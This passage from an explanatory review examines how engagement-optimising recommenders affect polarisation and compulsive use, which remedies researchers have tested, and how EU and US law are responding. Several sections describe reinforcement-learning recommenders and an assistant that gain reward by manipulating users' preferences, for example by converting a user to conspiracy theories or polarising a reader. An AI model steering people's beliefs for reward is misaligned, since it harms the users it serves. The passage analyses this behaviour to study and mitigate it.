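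People who had chosen the chronological feed may also be more easily swayed, or differ in some other way the survey didn't measure. The experiment tested X's ranker as it stood in 2023, so we can't separate the effect of the engagement objective from that of anything else the company built in.

### Five alternative rankers over six months

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer test on Facebook, Reddit and X, which ran from September 2024 to February 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternative rankers. Two rankers promoted posts that showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and one of these also demoted insults and outrage. Of the other three, one added news from 95 credible outlets, one showed political posts likely to interest both parties, and one showed posts that contradicted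 political stereotypes.

Taken together, the five reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 SD. People felt warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own, which narrowed the gap between the two ratings by 1.5 degrees. The largest reductions in the index came from adding news (0.044 SD) and from promoting constructive posts while demoting toxic ones (0.042 SD).

The evidence for the combined effect on polarisation is modest. The effect was significant at the usual 5% level but not at 1%, and polarisation was one of ten main outcomes, seven of which showed no significant change. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey. However, all five rankers moved polarisation in the same direction, and the extension could change feeds only on computers, while people do most of their browsing on phones.

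Time on Facebook fell by 22 seconds a day and on Reddit by 12, but time on X rose by 19. So X's existing ranking may not have been the best one for keeping these people on the site. The new rankers made people less hostile to each other, but people also reported slightly worse experiences (by 0.038 SD), mainly with the rankers that added news or challenged stereotypes.

Two other recent experiments compared engagement-based ranking with alternatives. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* reports that a ranking meant to bridge political divides increased agreement between liberals and conservatives in some cases, and that a different ranking made factual judgements more accurate than either engagement-based or random order did. In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism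 and Polarization* (2025), combining personalised results with a reward for engagement made audiences more polarised and led them to more extreme material. The experiment tested the two features together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

### Why the results seem to conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from studies measuring different things. Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's ranking immediately worsened readers' opinions of their political opponents, but such reactions can fade, as the changes in anger did in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment. Gauthier and colleagues found changes in views on current events but not in party loyalty, which is usually harder to shift in a few weeks.

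The experiments also changed feeds by very different amounts. Hostile posts made up about 10.6% of the feeds that Piccardi and colleagues studied, so removing 91% of those posts changed nearly one post in ten. The comparable figure for political posts in Nyhan and colleagues' experiment was about one in 80.

A chronological feed changes many things at once. Guess and colleagues' participants saw more politics but less incivility, and the effects of these two changes could have cancelled out. On X, switching feeds changed the political slant of what people saw more than the amount of politics, with political posts making up 50% of the algorithmic feed and 47% of the chronological one.

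A finding of "no measurable effect" is also consistent with a very small effect. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out only changes of 0.12 SD or more, and Stray and colleagues found a change less than a quarter of that size.

All these experiments changed the feed for only a small share of users. Politicians, journalists and others who post for attention would have a reason to change what they write if a platform changed its ranking for everyone. The effect might then be much larger than any of these studies found, but none of them could measure it.

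### How much use is compulsive?

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) estimated how much social media use people would avoid if they had full self-control. In a randomised experiment, they temporarily paid some people to use social media less. Use stayed lower after the payments ended, which suggests that it is partly a habit. They also let some people set limits on their own future screen time, which a person with perfect self-control would not need. These people cut their use substantially.

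They fitted an economic model to these results and concluded that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. For someone who spends two hours a day on social media, that would be about 37 minutes. The figure depends on the model's assumptions, and it is an average share of use, not the share of users who are addicted. They also found that people were partly unaware of their self-control problems, which undermines the assumption in Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan's model that people visit only when they correctly expect to benefit.

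Allcott and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, compared people who left a platform for the six weeks before the 2020 election with people who left for one week. The six-week group scored better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. These average gains are small, and they could come from avoiding election news as well as from breaking a habit.

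None of this separates the effect of ranking from that of notifications, endless scrolling or friends who expect a reply. The chronological feeds in 2020 substantially reduced the time people spent on Facebook and Instagram, so ranking accounts for some use. But people may have valued the lost time, regretted it or felt a mixture of both. To find out, researchers would have to ask people in both groups how much they wanted to use the platform and compare the answers with how much they used it. Zou and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that people return to a service out of habit, compulsion or a lack of alternatives as well as satisfaction.

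### Did YouTube's reinforcement learning radicalise viewers?

In June 2019, *The Making of a YouTube Radical*, an article by Kevin Roose in the *New York Times*, described a young American who had adopted far-right views while watching YouTube. It also described the REINFORCE system as a way to keep people watching for longer by expanding their tastes. But the man's views changed mostly between 2014 and 2016, probably before YouTube had launched that system, so it probably doesn't explain most of the change.

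YouTube's published tests of REINFORCE don't settle the question, because they didn't measure how extreme the videos were. The system recommended more videos that the old recommender didn't favour, but these could have been on any topic.

Browsing records offer little evidence that recommendations commonly lead people to extremism. In *Examining the Consumption of Radical Content on YouTube*, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2021) followed more than 300,000 Americans from 2016 to 2019. Viewers of far-right videos remained a small and stable share of people who watched news on the site, and the team found no evidence that recommendations systematically led people to such videos. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) studied 1,181 people in 2020 and found that most views of extremist channels came from a small group who already had high racial and gender resentment. These viewers often reached the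 channels through subscriptions and links from other sites. Milli and colleagues cite such findings as a sign that deliberate choice may explain much of this viewing.

These results have limits too. In 2019 YouTube began recommending less borderline content, so data from 2020 can't show how the earlier system behaved. People may also subscribe to a channel because YouTube recommended it, just as people on X followed accounts that had been recommended to them.

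Audits replace real viewers with automated accounts that follow recommendations. Haroon and colleagues (2023) ran 100,000 such accounts on YouTube. As right-leaning accounts followed longer chains of recommendations, they received more videos that matched their politics, but the videos didn't become meaningfully more extreme. The share from channels that the team classed as problematic rose but never exceeded 2.5%. An audit can measure what YouTube recommends but not how it affects people, because an automated account accepts whatever comes next, whereas a person can ignore it or search for something worse.

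Liu and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with nearly 9,000 participants on a site that imitated YouTube and found that slanted recommendations had limited short-term effects on their political opinions. Overall, the evidence is against widespread radicalisation by recommendations, but it can't rule out a strong effect on a few people or a slow one over years. None of these studies compared viewers who had the RL system with viewers who didn't.

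### What it would take to isolate reinforcement learning

Researchers outside a platform can reorder posts with a browser extension, but they can't retrain the recommender that chose them. To isolate the effect of RL, a platform would have to run the experiment itself or give outsiders unusual access. Ie and colleagues' live test at YouTube is a good starting point because it changed only the ranker's objective, but it measured only engagement.

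A fuller version would randomly assign users to recommenders with the same candidates and the same reward but different discount factors: zero, one that covers a session and one that covers several weeks. If the long-term recommender also had a different reward, such as retention instead of clicks, the test couldn't separate the effects of the two changes. Each recommender would also need to learn only from its own group's data, as in YouTube's exploration experiment. Otherwise, the short-term recommender could learn from user habits that the long-term one had created.

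The platform would survey people before the experiment and again months later about their political attitudes, satisfaction and whether they wanted to spend less time there. To detect a difference of 0.03 SD, about the size of the effect on polarisation in Stray and colleagues' experiment, it would need answers from roughly 18,000 people in each group. A large platform could collect that many, but it would have to check whether dissatisfied people were less likely to reply. It would also need to report results separately for heavy users, teenagers and people who say they struggle to stop, since an average could hide serious harm to a small group.

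Logging every item shown, with the probability of showing it and the predicted immediate response, would help to explain how any difference between the groups arose and whether it involved user tampering. The platform could then give both groups the same recommender for several weeks to test whether the difference lasted.

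## Making the objective safer

Platforms can change what their recommenders maximise without waiting for such an experiment. Engineers can change the reward, penalise a policy for changing its users, calculate the reward so that changing users earns nothing, or shorten the period over which rewards count. Companies can also give users more control, and governments can force companies to act.

### Rewarding satisfaction as well as engagement

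The most direct remedy is to ask people whether they liked what they watched and include their answers in the reward. Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues tried this in *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction*, using a large commercial platform that asks users to rate an item from their recent history from one to five. Only about 2% of users respond, and the platform gets roughly one rating for every few thousand interactions. Ratings are therefore far sparser than the watch time data they are meant to correct, and adding them to the reward only where they exist would have changed very little.

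The team instead added a second output to a REINFORCE candidate generator. It predicts p, the probability that a user would give an item four or five stars, for every item the user consumed. It reuses the user state and item vectors that the policy learns from plentiful engagement data, but its own training doesn't alter them. The best version of the reward was

reward = engagement × p if p is above 0.75, and 0 otherwise

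Suppose someone spends 20 minutes on a video with p = 0.7 and 10 minutes on one with p = 0.9. Multiplying time by p still gives the first video the higher score, 14 to 9. With the threshold, the first video scores zero. In live tests, multiplication alone reduced unsatisfying engagement but did not significantly increase satisfying engagement, while the version with the threshold did both.

The main test lasted over a month and compared the new generator with one that had an engagement-only reward:

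| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Satisfying engagement | +0.23% |
| Unsatisfying engagement | −0.93% |
| Five-star survey answers | +0.48% |
| One- and two-star survey answers | −1.89% |
| Likes | +0.53% |
| Dislikes | −1.11% |
| Dismissed recommendations | −3.03% |

Survey answers were too rare to be the main measure, so the first two rows rely on another model that predicts them. Sparse feedback therefore affected the evaluation as well as the training. This model can also make the same mistakes as the satisfaction model in the reward, because both learn from the same kind of survey. The changes in likes, dislikes and dismissals are more convincing because the satisfaction model did not use those signals.

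The loss of engagement was probably small. Assuming the first two rows together cover all engagement, the total fell only if more than about a fifth of it was unsatisfying to begin with.

Response bias is harder to deal with. Most of the answers were favourable, so the team gave unfavourable ones three to five times as much weight in training and then rescaled the predictions to match the original proportions. This helps the model recognise bad experiences, but it doesn't correct for who chose to answer.

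Ratings of single items are also weak evidence of whether someone wanted to watch forty of them. And a system that maximises satisfaction can still gain by making people easier to satisfy. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily. If the assistant learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits, it will soothe her, and she will end up truly satisfied. Survey rewards can reduce the gain from content that people watch and regret, but they don't remove the incentive for user tampering.

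### Penalising changes in taste

In a 2022 study, Carroll and colleagues simulated users whose tastes move around a circle and tried to remove the benefit to the recommender of shifting those tastes. This required them to estimate tastes that nobody can observe, including those that users would have developed with a different recommender.

Researchers trained a transformer on records of what users saw and chose. At each step, the network estimates the user's current tastes, and an assumed rule converts those tastes into a probability of choosing each available item. Training adjusts the network until the probabilities fit the recorded choices. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the researchers sample a choice from the model, add it to the user's history and repeat the process. With random recommendations, the same procedure gives a rough estimate of how tastes would develop if nothing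 steered them.

The new objective adds up three values for each item a user chooses:

reward = value by current tastes + value by original tastes + value by tastes under random recommendations

A policy can still change a user's tastes, but it gets the most reward from items that would also have suited the user's original tastes, or the tastes they would otherwise have developed. The table shows results for RL policies, all scored by the simulated users' true tastes. The last two columns are for policies trained only on the learned model of users, as a real platform's policy probably would be.

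| How the chosen items are valued | True users, no penalty | True users, penalty | Learned model, no penalty | Learned model, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current tastes | 7.49 | 5.28 | 6.40 | 5.48 |
| Original tastes | −0.08 | 6.21 | −1.24 | 5.61 |
| Tastes under random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 | −1.83 | 4.43 |

The penalty worked almost as well with the learned model as with the true users. However, the learned model overestimated the combined score of the policy that most needed checking, the unpenalised one trained on it, at 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. It still ranked that policy well below the penalised one, so a platform using the model would have made the right choice here.

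The penalty reduced engagement (top row) by 30% with the true users and 14% with the learned model. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight, but Kuaishou's engineers treat a 0.1% change in app time as significant. The loss on a real platform could be much lower, because the simulation gave RL an unusually strong incentive to change users, and because designers can choose a smaller penalty.

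The method also depends on the assumed rule for how people choose. A moderately wrong rule did little harm in the simulation, but the training data came from a mixture of recommenders. A platform that has used only one recommender will have less evidence of how people respond to others.

A more basic objection is that the penalty also applies to changes people welcome. If a recommender introduces someone to jazz, the new objective scores the recommender's later choices partly by the tastes of a person who never discovered jazz. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method is conservative. They propose it as a way to flag any change that designers have not listed as safe. Designers can add to the list, but someone still has to decide what belongs on it.

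### Which changes are legitimate?

Carroll, Foote and colleagues looked for a general rule to settle this. They extended the Markov decision process so that the reward function can change with a person's "cognitive state", which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. In their main example, a system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob currently rates this at −100, but would rate further exposure at +100 once he believed the theories.

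An RL recommender receives whatever reward the user gives at the time. It loses 100 the first time it shows Bob such material and gains 100 each time after that, so converting him increases its total reward if it plans more than two steps ahead. Bob would want never to be shown the material before he is converted and always to be shown it afterwards, so no policy is best by both sets of preferences.

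A model of how someone's tastes change can't show by itself which changes are legitimate, however accurate it is. In Bob's case, most people would say that only the original Bob should count. But if the same numbers described a course that a student hates at first and later values, the later judgement would seem the better one.

The researchers compared eight possible standards and found a flaw in each. Five of them show the range of problems:

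| Standard for judging recommendations | Problem |
|---|---|
| Tastes at the time | Rewards converting Bob |
| Tastes at the end | Rewards converting Bob even if the system looks only one step ahead |
| Tastes at the start | If Bob starts as a believer, rewards keeping him one after he has doubts |
| Tastes the person would have had without the system | Gives no credit for helping people to improve on those tastes |
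| Every set of tastes the person could come to have must find the result at least as good as having no system | In Bob's case, allows the system to do nothing at all |

Relying on a person's original tastes can also produce a result they hate. The researchers adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants above all to be a poet but would dislike the life. A system that served only his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him one.

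The other standards are no better. Requiring the system to leave people's tastes exactly as they would have been without it usually rules out any action. Looking one step ahead has its own problems, and declaring one set of tastes correct assumes an answer to the question of which tastes are correct.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic. People help friends whose wishes change without having a theory of which wishes count, so an AI system might also make compromises that most people find acceptable. A platform could start by asking users which of their interests they would like to develop. This would again give priority to users' present tastes, but they could revise their answers.

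### Removing the incentive

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to avoid ranking people's preferences. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate deliberately, and they treat users' preferences as delicate. They aim for a system that gains nothing by changing preferences, rather than one that tries to keep them fixed.

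In Kasirzadeh and Evans's causal diagram, one path leads from a recommendation to the user's hidden preferences and from there to later rewards. A path-specific objective excludes that path. For each possible recommendation, the system estimates future rewards as if the user's preferences had developed in a default way, for example as they would have under a trusted recommender.

In the earlier example, a left-wing user's click rate on left-wing articles rises from 40% to 75% after eight right-wing ones. Over 30 recommendations, the plan of showing those eight first and left-wing articles afterwards brought in 17.3 expected clicks, compared with 12 from showing left-wing articles throughout. If the default is that preferences stay as they are, a path-specific objective counts the last 22 articles at the original 40%. The plan's score falls to 0.8 + 8.8 = 9.6, which is below 12, so the system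 would no longer choose it.

If the user becomes more partisan for some other reason, the system can still adapt. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that could reach an ice cream sooner by pushing someone off a path into a river. Under the path-specific objective, the agent takes the long way round, but it uses the path if the person has already fallen in.

They tested the method in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender. The defaults they tried were fixed preferences, random recommendations and a simple rule that slowly strengthens each user's preference for their favourite topic. All three slowed the change in users' preferences without much loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to the training time. Krueger and colleagues had proposed moving each learner to a different set of users at every step, so that it would rarely benefit from changes it had caused.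 In the new test, this slowed the change in preferences at first but led to more change in the end.

Preferences continued to drift under every method, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they repeated the same topics. A system with no incentive to radicalise users will still do so if the material they find most interesting also happens to radicalise them. Removing the incentive therefore makes a system safe only if its side effects on preferences are unlikely to be harmful, a property that Farquhar and colleagues call stability. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already face influences from many directions, but acknowledge that stability is hard to prove.

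There is also the practical difficulty that experiments alone can't measure path-specific effects beyond a single step, however many users take part. Nobody can observe how a person would respond to one series of recommendations while having the tastes that another series would have produced. The system has to estimate that response from a model of users, with the same risks of error as in Carroll and colleagues' method.

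Designers must also decide what counts as delicate. In the simulation, preferences counted as delicate but loyalty (how often users came back) did not, on the assumption that a platform earns loyalty through good service. A system with this objective could still gain by making people return compulsively.

### Shortening the horizon

A simpler way to weaken the incentive is to lower the discount factor or count rewards over a shorter period, which requires no model of how tastes change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues point out that a system trained over five steps can't learn a plan that takes eight, and that a short horizon leaves less time to make up for any reward lost while changing the user. They also prove that, in a simple setting where a change in the user is permanent, a long enough horizon always makes the change worthwhile for the system if the average reward afterwards is higher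 than anything available without it.

But a system with a short horizon also ignores the later harm from bad recommendations. Suppose a misleading video earns a reward of 1.0 and an honest one 0.8, but after one misleading video the user trusts the site less, so every later recommendation earns only 0.5. A system with a one-step horizon chooses the misleading video. Over two steps, starting with the misleading video earns a total of 1.5 and showing two honest ones earns 1.6, so a system with a two-step horizon chooses the honest videos.

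The plan to polarise the left-wing user takes about 15 recommendations to become worthwhile, so a system that always looked ten recommendations ahead would avoid both problems. But a real platform doesn't know these numbers, and the right horizon for one kind of influence may be wrong for another. According to Carroll, Foote and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

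A short horizon doesn't prevent the feedback loops that arise even when a system doesn't plan ahead. Engineers can also still run repeated tests and each time choose the version of a short-horizon ranker that brings people back most often.

### Leaving the choice to users

Users can also decide for themselves what to see. Platforms offer buttons for rejecting a topic, limits on screen time and feeds that don't depend on a person's past behaviour. With such controls, designers don't have to decide which changes in taste are good for people.

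Controls only work if people use them. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, about a quarter of participants had been using X's chronological feed beforehand. People who join a paid study may not be typical, but this suggests that most users keep the algorithmic feed even when an alternative is easily available. Chronological feeds also have disadvantages, such as the extra untrustworthy content they showed in the 2020 election experiments.

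Limits on screen time can help, as in Allcott and colleagues' experiment, but their design matters. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) says that TikTok's time-management tools do not seem effective because users can easily dismiss them, and that its parental controls demand time and skill from parents. Chan (2026), in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*, reports that the Commission also considers TikTok's "not interested" button ineffective at reducing how often harmful content appears.

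Controls also place the burden on people who may already find it hard to stop. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) makes this criticism of the EU's latest proposals in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, written for the campaign group European Digital Rights. One answer is to change the default, for instance by keeping autoplay off until someone turns it on. People who never open the settings then get the safer version.

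### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) already regulates recommenders. Article 27 requires online platforms to explain in their terms and conditions the main factors that determine what they recommend, and any options users have to change them. Article 38 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling. Articles 34 and 35 require these platforms to assess and reduce serious risks from their services, including risks to users' well-being.

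The Act does not prohibit engagement-based ranking or RL. In 2026, however, the Commission used the duties to assess and reduce risks to challenge how large platforms design their feeds:

| Date in 2026 | Company | Subject of the preliminary findings |
|---|---|---|
| 6 February | TikTok | Infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations |
| July | TikTok | Protection of minors |
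| 10 July | Meta | The same kinds of feature on Instagram and Facebook |
| 6 November | TikTok | "Rabbit holes" of similar videos in the For You feed |

These findings are preliminary, and the companies can respond before the Commission decides. A final decision against TikTok could bring a fine of up to 6% of its annual revenue. TikTok called the November findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users direct control over what they see.

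The February findings are directly relevant to using retention as a reward. The European Commission criticised TikTok for disregarding possible signs of compulsive use, including how often people open the app and how long minors spend on it at night. Kuaishou's tests of RLUR counted one of these signs, more frequent app opens, as a success.

The November case is about the recommender itself, specifically its repeated recommendations of similar videos, on subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image, because of what a user has watched before (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). Chan reports that the Commission wants TikTok to give more weight to users' explicit preferences and to stop relying on viewing time. Christakopoulou and colleagues' reward would meet only part of this demand, since it still multiplies satisfaction by engagement. Officials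 said EU regulators had never before directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*).

In the Meta case, the Commission wants autoplay and infinite scroll off by default, real breaks in screen time and a recommender that is "less engagement-oriented". Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) raises the question of whether such demands have a sound legal basis. The DSA requires companies to assess and reduce risks but doesn't specify how far a recommender may optimise for engagement. The Commission would presumably reply that a duty to reduce a risk means little if a company can leave the main cause of that risk in place.

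New legislation may settle some of this. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, note that two recent Commission proposals, the KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. The Commission published the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, reports that the proposal would let users switch off addictive features. The Commission estimates that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion a year in consumer harm, including the value of lost time.

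*Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) sees significant advances in the proposal but questions its scope, coherence and whether it would protect people effectively. The proposal is not yet law. The European Parliament and the Council had yet to take positions when the Commission published it, according to *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026).

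### American laws and trials

New York's SAFE for Kids Act and California's Senate Bill 976, both passed in 2024, restrict "addictive feeds" for minors unless a parent consents. These are feeds that select posts using data about the user. Feeds made up of accounts the user follows are still allowed. Because the laws target personalisation rather than long-term objectives, they apply equally to short-sighted rankers and RL policies. In September 2025 a federal appeals court largely declined to block the California law while a technology industry challenge continued.

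American courts have also begun to hold companies liable for the design of their services. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young woman who said she became addicted to their platforms as a child, and awarded $6 million. The verdict came a day after one against Meta in New Mexico (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). In June a judge refused to overturn the Los Angeles verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and by mid-July both companies were appealing (NewsRadio WFLA, *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict*, 2026).

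Some of Meta's critics are uneasy about these verdicts too. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) calls Meta a terrible company but warns people who welcome the outcome to consider what they are supporting. The design of a feed is hard to separate from the speech in it, since endless scrolling would not hook anyone if the posts were dull. Making companies liable for design could therefore pressure them to remove lawful material.

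The experiments on Facebook and Instagram partly answer this objection, because people spent much less time on the platforms when they changed the order of posts without banning any. But a jury can find a whole service harmful without deciding how much of the harm came from the ranking, the notifications or the posts. The Los Angeles verdict therefore gives engineers little guidance on which objective would have been acceptable.
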